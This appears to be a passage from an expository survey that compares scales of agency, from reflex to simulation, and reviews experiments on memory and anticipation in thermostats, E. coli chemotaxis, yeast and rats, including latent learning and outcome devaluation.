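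A six-level extension of the tower gives imitation its own level. Systems on the first four levels do what worked for their ancestors, what worked for themselves, what worked for others like them, and what worked when they imagined it. On the fifth level, a system learns from experience how to run these processes, for example how many plans to consider and when to rely on a routine. On the sixth, it learns these methods by copying others or by imagining how they would turn out. Each higher level requires more computation and handles more kinds of situations. Two of the six levels lie above plain simulation, so this scale can distinguish systems that would all reach the top of Friston's.

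Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, ranks agency by layers of control in his 2022 book *The Evolution of Agency*. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, and Evolution* (2023), a discussion of the book, his basic model is the thermostat's loop of goal, sensor and comparison. But he ascribes agency only to organisms that act flexibly toward a goal in novel contexts, and denies it to *C. elegans*. He distinguishes four types of agency and gives an example of each: goal-directed (lizards), intentional (squirrels), rational (great apes) and socially normative (humans).

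A system moves up Tomasello's scale when it gains a layer that monitors and controls the one below. According to chapter notes on his *Evolution of Agency*, mammals are the first to have an executive tier, which simulates possible actions before the animal carries one out. Apes can also reflect on their own decision-making, and humans form joint goals and hold one another to shared standards.

*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that there is no reason to start the scale with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. *Agency and Cognitive Development* applies the scale to child development, treating infants as goal-directed from birth, toddlers as intentional from 9 to 12 months, and preschool children as able to think about their own thinking from age three or four.

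### Ranking by projection

In *Projective Simulation and the Taxonomy of Agency*, Homeyer and Lini (2015) tried to combine behaviour and physical make-up in one scale, arguing that neither is enough alone. If we compare agents only by behaviour, we can put machines and animals on the same scale, but we cannot distinguish an agent that processes its inputs from one that acts at random and gets lucky. If we look only at physical structure, we leave out the surroundings that the agent's internal processes are about.

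They use learning to show how descriptions from outside and inside can be joined. From outside, learning is a change in behaviour, and from inside it is a change in connections between nerve cells. The psychologist Donald Hebb linked the two by describing how cells that are active together strengthen their connection, which makes the same activity more likely next time.

Homeyer and Lini also use projection to link behaviour and physical structure in their account of agency. An agent that projects behaves flexibly when its surroundings change or become more complex. Physically, projection requires internal loops through which the agent can change its own state. They call projection a "second order quality" because it exists only through the combination of behaviour and structure.

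They therefore start from one feature and use it to sort the agents, whereas taxonomies usually define categories first and then list the features of each. They draw a graph with behaviour on one axis and physical realisation on the other, and place three agents on it. A standard AI program that does not project comes lowest. The PS agent, which runs on Briegel and De las Cuevas's model of projective simulation, comes next because it can take account of events that have not occurred. Humans come highest because, unlike the PS agent, they can project other agents as well as themselves. For example, if Alice has seen how Bob handles a certain situation, she can ask herself what Bob would do before she acts.

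Homeyer and Lini leave open whether these are discrete steps. They draw both a stepped and a continuous line through the three points. Their argument favours at least one real step, where projection begins, but they call this support inconclusive.

The scale ranks three agents but has no units, so it gives no distances between them. They acknowledge that it would be hard to measure the physical realisation of such different agents in one way. The two steps also differ in kind, since the PS agent ranks above the ordinary program because it simulates at all, while the human ranks above the PS agent because of what the human can simulate. Everything from a thermostat to a well-trained Q-learning program belongs to the non-projecting class, so the scale is of little use for the lower half of the range.

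### Five systems on four scales

The table places five systems on four of the scales. Entries in italics are inferences from the definitions. The others follow placements by the scale's creators or the writers discussed above.

| System | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Russell and Norvig | Dennett | Friston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with heater | *Feedback, non-predictive* | *Simple reflex* | *Off the scale* | Reactive |
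| Bacterium | Feedback, non-predictive | *Model-based reflex* | *Darwinian* | *Reactive* |
| Maze-trained rat | Predictive, low order | *Goal-based early in training, reflex later* | Skinnerian, perhaps Popperian | Possibly intentional |
| PS agent | *Depends on the task* | Utility-based, according to Homeyer and Lini | *Popperian by the looser standard* | *Reactive in its simplest form* |
| Human | Predictive, high order | *Utility-based* | Gregorian | Intentional |

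The thermostat and the bacterium share a class on the 1943 scale because both keep correcting their behaviour using signals from outside, but only the bacterium needs memory. A bacterium such as *E. coli* compares the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a few seconds ago, so it has to store something, like the taxi that keeps the previous video frame. A simple thermostat needs only the current temperature. Dennett's tower has no place for the thermostat, since thermostats did not evolve by natural selection. The thermostat's grade on the 1943 scale also depends on whether we count the heater as part of it. Without the heater, it only switches energy that remains outside it, and its behaviour would count as passive.

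Some of the scales grade the rat as a species, while others grade a particular performance. Rosenblueth and Friston and their co-authors describe what rats, or mammals in general, may be capable of. Russell and Norvig's types describe how an agent is choosing now, so the same rat can change type when it stops heading for a place and starts repeating a turn. Even early in training, the rat may only be heading for a known location, so its behavior in the maze is not enough to establish that it is goal-based or Popperian.

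The rankings differ most on the PS agent, which falls at the top of one scale and the bottom of another. Homeyer and Lini call it utility-based because it evaluates possible outcomes before acting, but by their own description it does not calculate expected utility, which Russell and Norvig's utility-based agent does. The PS agent moves randomly through its memory until it reaches an episode that triggers an action, and rewards make the successful paths more likely. In the simplest case, where each percept leads straight to an action, this is close to the stored values of Q-learning, which Friston and his co-authors call reactive. An agent that also composes new episodes and checks them against past rewards has a better claim to be Popperian. "PS agent" therefore covers designs that deserve different grades. On the 1943 scale, its class varies with the task, partly because a reward that arrives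 after an action cannot correct it while it is under way.

All four scales put humans at the top, but the requirements for the top level differ. A route planner that weighs time against tolls is in the same top category as humans on Russell and Norvig's scale, but it lacks the culture and language that make a creature Gregorian.

### What a grader has to decide

A scale of agency can rank systems by behaviour or by mechanism. Behaviour is easier to observe, and it allows comparisons between systems made of different materials. But similar behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. Beaver dams look planned, but when a researcher played recordings of running water, beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett uses this experiment to argue that beavers rely on special-purpose routines with little knowledge of the overall project. Since the range from reflex to simulation concerns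 what happens between perception and action, it makes more sense to define its levels by mechanism and use behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of that mechanism.

The scales also differ on whether learning has to come before simulation. On Dennett's tower it does, and Barzegar and colleagues also put the use of stored history below the invention of new scenarios. But a car's route planner can simulate without learning if nothing in it changes afterwards. An engineer supplies the map and the search method, and the program compares journeys it has never made. Dennett could answer that the information in the planner's inner environment must have come from somewhere, and that the engineer did the learning. That is a fair point about the planner's history, but the planner can still compare new journeys without learning anything itself.

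Russell and Norvig avoid this problem because they treat learning as an addition to any of their four types. A learning taxi has a component that compares its results with a fixed standard and adjusts whatever needs it, whether a braking rule, a model of wet roads or the value it puts on a smooth ride. For grading, it is best to record learning separately from how the system chooses its actions, as they do.

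Imitation should probably be recorded separately too. The six-level ladder puts it between trial-and-error learning and simulation, but Godfrey-Smith cites reports of imitation in tortoises and stingrays, so there is little reason to treat it as a step toward planning. He also describes a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in which copiers spread through a population of trial-and-error learners because they avoid the effort of learning for themselves. Once copiers are common, many of them copy behaviour that no longer suits the environment. At equilibrium the population is on average no better off than it was without them. An animal that has copied a route may follow it as a fixed response or use it to plan, so we can't infer how it now chooses from the fact that it imitated.

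Whether agency rises in steps or continuously is harder to settle. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, writes of "qualitatively distinct agentive architectures". In *Mind Everywhere*, by contrast, intelligence comes in degrees and even groups of cells can have goals. Dennett combines the two views, describing a gradual process with plateaus. Much of this conflict disappears if we ask about one property at a time. Whether a system stores anything about its earlier percepts is a yes-or-no question, as is whether it works out the consequences of actions it has not taken, but how much it stores and how far ahead it looks are matters of degree.

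For the higher forms of agency, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, replace the single scale with a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and a sponge larva that swims toward light have low but different profiles. Two profiles often can't be ranked against each other, since one agent may plan better and the other learn better.

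### Which scale suits which purpose

The 1943 scale is still useful for judging whether a system can follow or intercept a moving target, and it requires no knowledge of the system's internal workings. Russell and Norvig's types suit programs whose code or design the grader can examine. Dennett's tower, with Godfrey-Smith's branches, is better for studying the order in which animals acquired their abilities. Tomasello's types suit comparisons between apes and children, especially where self-control or cooperation matters, but they cannot distinguish among the many simple organisms below his limit.

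Friston's classes are most useful when a researcher can write down a model of the system and check whether its choices depend on predicted observations or on a distant goal. Homeyer and Lini's ranking separates simulating one's own future from simulating someone else's, which most of the others do not. The six-level ladder is better for systems that can also change how they plan.

Russell and Norvig's order is the best starting point for placing a system between reflex and simulation, with utility treated as a refinement of the goal-based type and with learning and imitation noted separately. Under this scheme, the car's route planner gets a high grade for simulation and a note that it does not learn. A rat that has learned to turn right, and now does so wherever it starts, gets a low grade for simulation and a note that it learns.

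## Testing for memory and feedback

Russell and Norvig rank systems with internal state above simple reflex systems. An investigator can test for internal state from outside by giving a system the same input after two different histories and comparing the responses.

A pure reflex gets its action *a* from the present percept *s* alone:

$$a_t = f(s_t)$$

A system with memory also uses an internal state *m*, which each input updates:

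$$a_t = f(s_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, s_t)$$

History makes no difference under the first equation, but it can under the second if the two histories leave different values of *m* and the response to the test input depends on that value. When responses are partly random, the investigator has to repeat the test many times with each history and compare how often each response occurs.

### A thermostat with one bit of memory

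Suppose a thermostat switches the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leaves it as it was in between. At 20 degrees, the heater is on if the room has warmed from 18 and off if it has cooled from 22. The input is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the thermostat's state. That state has two possible values, so it carries log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. It records only which threshold the temperature crossed last, so a week at 5 degrees and a minute at 18.9 leave it in the same state.

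A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees has no memory. At 19.5 degrees it turns the heater on, whatever the temperature was before.

At 18 degrees both thermostats switch the heater on whatever their history, so an investigator who tested only at 18 would miss the memory in the first one. A negative result therefore applies only to the inputs and histories tested. A positive result can mislead if something other than the history changed between the two trials. The test also detects any stored effect, whether or not the system uses it, so the metal ball that no longer fits through its ring after a morning in the sun would pass.

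Feedback needs a separate test because a system can have feedback without memory, as the single-threshold thermostat does. The investigator can test for feedback by putting the thermostat's sensor in a box that stays at 18 degrees, which cuts the loop. The heater then runs without stopping, whereas a heater on a timer would keep to its schedule. A combination lock has memory without feedback. Its response to the last digit depends on the earlier ones, but the opened door sends nothing back to the lock.

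### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues divide systems more finely, by how they transform their input and whether the transformation itself changes. In Class I, the output *R* is the input *I* multiplied by a gain α, plus random noise ε:

$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\, I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The gain may drift over time, but the input never changes it. Kagan and colleagues describe these systems as memoryless and invertible, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the input from the output, apart from the noise. Their examples include simple reflexes, resistors, decision trees and on/off thermostats.

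Class II systems apply a fixed transformation 𝒯:

$$R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$$

The system transforms its input irreversibly, and its internal states let past inputs affect the response. One suggested example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

In Class III, the system's own output changes the transformation:

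$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

Here 𝒢 is the rule of adaptation. Kagan and colleagues place biological neural networks and recurrent artificial ones in this class.

They simulated one system of each kind. The first, a "thermostatic switch", multiplies its input by one of two gains, and a timer alternates between them. The second is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it received earlier. The third, a "memristive bioreceptor", is a memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity and baseline according to slow averages of its own activity.

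To detect memory, Kagan and colleagues drove each system with a smooth wave and plotted output against input. If a system has memory, the plot can form a loop, known as hysteresis, because the same input gives one output as the wave rises and another as it falls. This is a graphical version of the same-input test. The switch produced two straight lines, one for each gain. The memristor produced a loop and retraced it every cycle, while the bioreceptor's loop drifted during the last 50 seconds of the simulation. Kagan and colleagues point out that a loop shows that a system has memory but does not measure how much.

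Two further measures track adaptation. The first is a straight line fitted to the data in a four-second window, which moves forward about a second at a time. Its slope shows how strongly the system responds, and its height shows the baseline. As the wave sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the memristor's slope settled to a constant, while the bioreceptor's rose clearly after 30 to 40 seconds. The second measure is the delay between a change of sign in the input and the matching change in the output. The switch had no delay, the memristor had a small, constant one, and the bioreceptor's grew steadily.

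Kagan and colleagues require Class III for agency but do not consider it sufficient.

### Checking the classes against their examples

Their definitions conflate two properties, whether a system remembers past inputs and whether an observer can recover the input from the output. The table shows each property separately for five systems. The last two columns follow from the equations and ignore noise. The third row assumes that a "bang-bang" thermostat has two thresholds.

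| System | Class according to Kagan and colleagues | Memory of past inputs | Input recoverable from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | I | No | Yes |
| Thermostat with one threshold | I | No | No |
| Thermostat with two thresholds | II | One bit | No |
| Ideal memristor | II | Yes | Yes, if the starting state is known |
| Memristive bioreceptor | III | Yes | Yes, if the starting state is known |

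The single-threshold thermostat fits neither Class I nor Class II. If the heater is on, the room could be at 12 degrees or at 17, so nobody can recover the temperature from the heater's state. By that criterion the thermostat belongs in Class II, and Kagan and colleagues list thresholding among the operations that the Class II transformation can perform. But it lacks the memory that Class II systems are supposed to have. Decision trees, another of their Class I examples, have the same problem, since many different inputs can end at the same branch.

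The memristor, the main example of a non-invertible system, turns out to be invertible under the equations that Kagan and colleagues give. The current through the device drives its internal state, so an observer who knows the starting state and has a record of the current can calculate the resistance at every moment and multiply it by the current to get the voltage.

The line between Classes II and III is also less firm than the formulas suggest. A memristor's resistance determines how it transforms voltage into current, and that current in turn changes the resistance, as the Class III formula describes. Kagan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the memristor's law and its parameters stay fixed. That is true, but fixed equations also govern the bioreceptor's adjustments. The main difference is that those adjustments are slower, so the bioreceptor's response might look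 fixed over a few seconds but visibly adapt over a minute.

The simulated thermostat raises a different problem because its timer runs independently of temperature. The switch might respond differently to the same input at two different times, and an investigator could mistake the timer's effect for memory. The investigator can avoid this by varying the switch's earlier inputs while keeping the clock time the same, or by starting each trial at a random point in the timer's cycle.

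The measures are therefore sounder than the classes. A loop in the input-output plot is good evidence of memory once the investigator has ruled out timers and other outside influences, and a drifting loop shows that the response is changing during the observation. For grading, it is simplest to consider memory alone and leave out invertibility.

The claim that agency requires Class III is harder to assess. Kagan and colleagues support it partly with intuitions about thermostats and partly with blindsight patients, who report no sense of agency over their responses. But a feeling of agency is not the same as agency, a problem that also affects the experiments Adlam and colleagues cite. The condition would also exclude the car's route planner for failing to adapt, though whether it adapts is a separate question from whether it simulates. Kagan and colleagues understandably do not call the condition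 sufficient, since the bioreceptor meets it with little more than an automatic volume control.

### How a bacterium compares the present with the past

The bacterium *E. coli* can swim toward food although it cannot steer. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation* (Segall, 1985) describes how it moves. The cell has long helical filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a *run* of about one second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, which points it in a random new direction. Runs toward a higher concentration of an attractant last longer than usual, which is enough to make the cell drift up the gradient. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

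The cell therefore needs a way to detect whether the concentration is rising. Comparing its front with its back would be hard. Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that, in a gradient that bacteria respond to strongly, the concentration at the two ends of a cell two micrometres long differs by only one part in 10,000. Chemotaxis still works at low concentrations where random variation in the number of nearby molecules far exceeds this difference. Comparing concentrations over time would be easier, because a swimming cell travels many times its own length.

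Macnab and Koshland tested this with *Salmonella typhimurium*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They moved the bacteria from one uniform concentration of the amino acid serine to another within about 200 milliseconds, so no gradient remained when they began observing. After a rise from 0 to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly. After a fall from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled and changed direction often. Normal swimming returned about 12 seconds after the fall, but could take up to five minutes to return after a rise. In a blind trial, two observers correctly identified whether the concentration had risen, fallen or stayed the same in all 15 cases.

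This is almost the same-input test, except that the two groups ended at different concentrations. Bacteria that stayed at a constant concentration swam normally, and their average speed was 27 to 29 micrometres per second whether there was no serine, 0.01 millimolar or 1 millimolar. Within this range, therefore, the change in concentration mattered rather than the final concentration, and Macnab and Koshland concluded that the bacteria have a rudimentary memory.

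Biologists have since worked out where that memory is. Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015) describe the pathway in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. An attractant binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, which makes an enzyme called CheA less active. CheA then attaches fewer phosphate groups to a protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate group makes the cell tumble, so the cell now tumbles less and its run continues.

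A slower process counteracts this one. The enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptor, which restores its activity. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them. As a cell swims in a gradient, methylation follows the concentration with a delay of a few seconds, so it provides a record of the recent concentration. In the notation above, the binding of attractant is *s* and the methylation is *m*. If the concentration has just risen, methylation has not caught up, and the cell tumbles less. Once methylation catches up, tumbling returns to normal even though the concentration is still high.

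Krembel and colleagues replaced the four sites where one receptor can take methyl groups with alanine, an amino acid that the cell's enzymes cannot methylate. Cells with the intact receptor spread about twice as far up a gradient as down it. With all four sites replaced, they spread equally in both directions. This is the expected result if methylation is the memory, but alanine also makes the receptor more active, so the missing memory may not explain the whole effect.

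Block, Segall and Berg measured how long the memory lasts in 1982. They fixed each cell to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell body, and released a very brief pulse of attractant nearby. Before the pulse, the cells turned anticlockwise, the direction that produces runs, 64% of the time. The probability of anticlockwise rotation peaked 0.4 seconds after the pulse, fell back to its starting value at 1 second, reached a minimum at 1.5 seconds and returned to normal at about 4 seconds. On a plot of probability against time, the rise above the baseline and the dip below it had equal areas.

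From further experiments, Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, confirmed that the cells give the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative one, and respond to the difference. If *c* is the share of receptors that have bound attractant, the signal is

$$D(t) = \int_0^1 w(\tau)\, c(t-\tau)\, d\tau \;-\; \int_1^4 v(\tau)\, c(t-\tau)\, d\tau$$

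where *w* and *v* are the weights for an input τ seconds ago. Because the two areas are equal, a constant concentration cancels out. If the weights were flat and *c* averaged 0.42 over the past second and 0.40 over the three seconds before, the signal would be +0.02 and the run would tend to continue.

Mutants without working CheR and CheB weighted the past second much as normal cells did, but lacked the negative part. After a small step in concentration, they failed to adapt for up to 12 seconds. They partially adapted to longer steps, so methylation may not be the only slow process in the cell. Even so, disabling part of a system can show which part holds its memory, while the same-input test establishes only that there is a memory somewhere inside.

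Tethering a cell also separates memory from feedback. When a cell swims freely, each run changes the concentration it meets, which affects when the run ends. When the cell is tethered, its motor still responds to the recent past, but the response no longer changes the next input. The mechanism also fits the bacterium's place on Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's scale, as a system with feedback but no prediction, because nothing in the pathway computes where the next run will lead.

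### Anticipation without simulation

Some microbes prepare for conditions that have not yet arrived. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, studied what happens when *E. coli* enters a mammal. The bacterium warms up in the mouth and runs low on oxygen later, in the gut. A cell that treated warmth as a sign of falling oxygen could shut down its oxygen-based metabolism in advance.

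The researchers grew the bacteria in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the genome. Warming from 25 to 37 degrees had an effect similar to removing oxygen, with a correlation of +0.39. The correlation was only 0.11 for salt stress and −0.06 for ultraviolet light, so a general stress response is an unlikely explanation. The warmed cells turned down genes for using oxygen even though dissolved oxygen was plentiful, at 18%, which would be a mistake for a cell that only corrected present disturbances.

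The cell senses warmth and responds by turning down certain genes. Natural selection has kept this link because of what usually happens next, but the cell does not need a model to predict it. Even a pure reflex could be anticipatory in this sense.

Tagkopoulos and colleagues also simulated the evolution of chemical networks in populations of artificial cells, using nine environments in which signals carried information about future food. In one of the hardest, food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not if both came together. One network evolved to produce the food-processing protein at the right moment. Only 11 of the 31 links between its components were essential, and the delay depended on how fast one protein broke down. The network used recent signals to prepare for food, without generating or comparing possible futures.

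In the gut, *E. coli* meets lactose before maltose, another sugar. In *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, Mitchell (2009) measured the activity of the genes for digesting each. Lactose partly switched on the maltose genes, raising their activity by about 0.37 on a scale where 1 is the highest activity he measured, but maltose did not affect the lactose genes. In the temperature experiments, by contrast, the link ran both ways, since a fall in oxygen also switched on genes that protect against heat. The link between the sugars reflects the order in which they appear, and not only, as with temperature and oxygen, that they occur together.

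Mitchell then ran what was in effect a same-input test. He grew two identical populations for three hours on glycerol, adding lactose to one, and then moved both to maltose. Two and a half hours later, the population exposed to lactose was larger. Reversing the order of the sugars gave no advantage, and neither did replacing lactose with galactose or sucrose. The cells' response to maltose therefore depended on their history, and only exposure to lactose before maltose, the usual order in the gut, helped.

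Mitchell found a similar pattern in wine yeast, which meets heat early in fermentation, then alcohol, and later oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage that comes with the switch to using oxygen. Mild heat followed by mild alcohol increased the cells' protection against severe oxidative stress 58-fold. For every pair of stresses he tested, protection was stronger when they came in their natural order than in the reverse. This could still be a side effect of a general defence against stress, so he tested 29 strains that each lacked one of the genes that heat switches on early. About 65% of them were more sensitive to oxidative stress than normal yeast, and none was more sensitive to heat, so the yeast was switching on genes during the heat that it did not yet need.

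In Mitchell's mathematical model, early preparation is worthwhile only if the second condition follows reliably and soon enough, and if the benefit outweighs the resources used to make proteins that are idle in the meantime. When the wait is long or the benefit modest, partial preparation works best in the model, and this is what the maltose genes show. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* describes a higher-stakes case in which the cholera bacterium, late in an infection, already switches on genes for surviving in water outside its host.

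### What happens when the order is reversed

An evolved link between two conditions helps only while they occur in their usual order. Tagkopoulos and colleagues reversed that order in the laboratory. Oxygen rose from 0 to 21% about 40 minutes after the temperature went up, and fell about 40 minutes after the temperature dropped. An ordinary *E. coli* cell responds to the warmth by shutting down its oxygen-based metabolism, just before oxygen becomes abundant, so it should grow poorly. Growth is the experimenters' measure of success, and using it doesn't imply that a bacterium has a measure of its own.

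The cell cannot avoid this error, because its wiring connects warmth directly to the genes. Nothing in that connection represents the fall in oxygen that is supposed to follow, so the cell has no forecast to compare with what happens and correct. Even if oxygen rises after every warming in the cell's life, the next warming will affect the genes in the same way.

The population did change, through selection. In fewer than 100 generations, its growth rate in the warm, oxygen-rich phase rose by more than 50%. The evolved cells' growth advantage over their ancestors was greatest just after oxygen rose, when the old response would have done the most harm. The correlation between the effects of warmth and of oxygen loss fell from 0.53 in the ancestors to 0.19 in the evolved cells at 16 minutes after warming, and from 0.39 to 0.06 at 44 minutes. This also counters the objection that warmth and low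 oxygen might affect the same genes for unavoidable chemical reasons, since such a link could not have weakened so quickly.

Mitchell found that a link can also fade when the second event stops following the first. He examined three lines of *E. coli* that had grown for 500 generations with lactose but no maltose. In all three, lactose had become much less effective at switching on the maltose genes, although the cells could still digest maltose. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, compare this to Pavlov's conditioning, in which a dog stops responding to the bell if food no longer follows. The comparison is helpful, but the dog changes during its own life, while the bacterial population changes as descendants with a weaker link replace those with a stronger one.

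Building a new link seems harder than losing an old one. Mitchell exposed one population of *E. coli* to maltose followed by heat, and another to maltose followed by lactose, for 113 daily cycles. He found no sign that either population had learned to prepare for the second event, though he notes that his tests may have been too crude to detect a small effect.

Microbes may also be able to pick up such patterns without evolving. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, used a model of metabolism to show that a modest extension of a common form of gene regulation could let a cell learn the statistics of a changing environment within its lifetime. To test whether real microbes do this, an experimenter would have to reverse the order of events and follow individual cells. If a cell's response changed before it divided,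 selection among its descendants could not explain the change.

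## Testing whether learned behaviour depends on expected outcomes

A bacterial population can lose an inherited response over generations, while the sea slug *Aplysia* changes its responses within its lifetime. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, the spout through which it expels water. This withdrawal weakens when light, harmless touches are repeated, but an electric shock to the tail makes the slug withdraw its gill more strongly at the next touch.

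The slug's policy has changed, since it now responds differently to the same touch. But each withdrawal is still a reflex, as Briegel pointed out, and nothing in the slug's nerve circuit represents what the withdrawal will achieve. Learning is a change in the rule of response, and a system can learn a great deal without representing the results of its actions. Psychologists have therefore developed tests for whether a learned response depends on an expected outcome.

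### Learning from reward without a model

The simplest way to learn from reward is to store one number for each action, its value *Q*, and move that number toward each reward *r* that follows the action:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the difference in brackets is the *prediction error*. Suppose a rat has never pressed a lever, so *Q* is 0, and each press brings a food pellet worth 1. If α is 0.2, the first press raises *Q* to 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, and the second raises it to 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36. As *Q* rises, the rat becomes more likely to press again. Researchers call this *model-free* learning because the learner needs no world model. Projective simulation learns in a similar way, by strengthening the steps that led to a reward.

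Often the reward comes several steps after the action. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule that the value of a situation moves toward the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. A rat that reaches food after five turns would first learn the value of the fifth turn, and the value would spread back to the first over later runs.

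The number 0.36 summarises past rewards but does not record that the reward was a pellet. If the rat comes to dislike pellets, the number stays at 0.36 until the rat presses the lever again and gets a different result. The tests below are all designed to detect this delay.

### Does agency require learning?

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that a system must have learned in order to be an agent. In his view, an agent must control what it does, which requires owning the mechanism behind its actions, and a system can own such a mechanism only by acquiring it through learning. He accepts that a newborn child is not yet an agent.

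Räz illustrates this with a game in which an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a defender tries to block the move. One defender, built on projective simulation, starts by guessing and gradually learns what the arrows mean. Another has the correct responses wired in. He denies the wired defender even rudimentary agency, because its designers determined everything it does. If the arrows reverse their meaning, the wired defender's success rate falls from 100% to zero, while the learner recovers.

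A designer could fix this by adding a simple rule to keep a move that worked and change one that failed. The wired defender would then cope with the reversal, and its responses would depend on its history. Räz still does not count it as an agent, because the designers have in effect stored an output for every possible history. In his view, real learning must change the function that links input to output.

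This distinction is hard to maintain, because designers also wrote the learner's rule, a fixed function that determines its next move from its history and some chance. The memristor raised the same problem, since its resistance changes according to a fixed law. Räz concedes that the learning rule and structure of the basic model are not "up to" the model. He looks to versions that can also alter their own structure, which makes ownership a matter of degree.

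A system built with full competence is a harder test. Suppose an engineer lets one defender learn for a thousand rounds, then copies its final settings and learning rule into a new machine. The two machines now choose moves in the same way and would adapt equally well to a reversal. On Räz's account, only the first owns its mechanism, at least until the copy has learned something for itself. This difference could matter for responsibility, since the engineer gave the copy its habits. But no test of how the machines choose could detect the difference, because it concerns where the mechanism came from.

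Räz also makes a practical argument, similar to Russell and Norvig's point about a complete table of responses. If every cell of a six-by-nine grid can be open or blocked, there are 2<sup>54</sup> possible mazes, or about 18 quadrillion, and no designer could store the best path for each. He concludes that learning becomes necessary in complex surroundings. But the car's route planner doesn't need stored answers, because it works out each path from a map that an engineer supplied. Learning is therefore necessary only when nobody can supply the relevant information in advance.

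### Latent learning

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found any and went on making many errors. The third group found food only from day 11 onward. This group's errors fell sharply on day 12, according to Macmillan's textbook summary *Latent Learning*. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that these rats then did as well as those that had found food from the start.

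The food was at the end of the maze, so on day 11 the rats had already made their errors when they found it. They did much better on day 12, after only one meal there. After one meal, a model-free learner that passes value back one step at a time would have improved only its last turn. One that credits the whole run would also have strengthened its wrong turns. The rats must have learned something about the layout during the runs without food. Tolman called this knowledge a cognitive map.

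The early runs seem to have been unrewarded. If getting out of the maze had been a reward, it should have reduced errors before day 11, but the group that never found food kept making many.

Later experiments found that how rats explore also affects how fast they later learn. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe a study by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored until they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group learned fastest.

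In a study by Sutherland and Linggard, rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had previously been on a platform in the wrong place at first took longer to find the right one than rats that had never been in the pool, but they soon became the faster group. A complete and neutral map would not obviously favour one place over another, so it seems more likely that the rats had stored something that partly reflected where their own exploration had led.

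### Outcome devaluation

Latent learning experiments show that rats can use information they acquired without reward. They show less clearly whether a rat already used to working for food does so because it expects that food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this by making the food unattractive after training.

Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by making it ill after it ate that food. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group, so all the rats had been ill and had come to dislike a food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving food, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others. This happened whether the rats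 had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

The rats have to be tested without food because, if pressing had delivered the spoiled food, a model-free learner would also have pressed less. Each unpleasant pellet would have lowered the value of pressing. Without food, such a learner would behave the same in both groups. If the value of pressing is 0.36 in both, one unrewarded press lowers it to 0.36 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.36) = 0.288 in both. The groups can differ only if the rats combine two things they learned separately: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

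Adams and Dickinson also checked that the control group's aversion was as strong as the experimental group's by letting the rats press for the foods again and measuring how readily they resumed. Without this check, a weaker aversion to food could have explained why the control rats pressed more.

Longer training can change the result. After enough practice, rats may keep pressing a lever at nearly the same rate for a food they would refuse to eat. Their aversion no longer affects the response, which has become a habit. Rats in the plus-maze changed in a similar way, from heading for a place to repeating a turn.

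Sensitivity to devaluation also depends on the schedule of rewards. If every press has the same chance of producing food, pressing faster brings more food, and the behaviour tends to remain sensitive. If food becomes available only after unpredictable intervals, extra presses gain little, and habits form more readily. Investigators therefore have to report how long and on what schedule an animal trained. Finding no effect of devaluation is weaker evidence than finding one, because a mild aversion or a small group of animals could hide a real effect.

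### The two-step task

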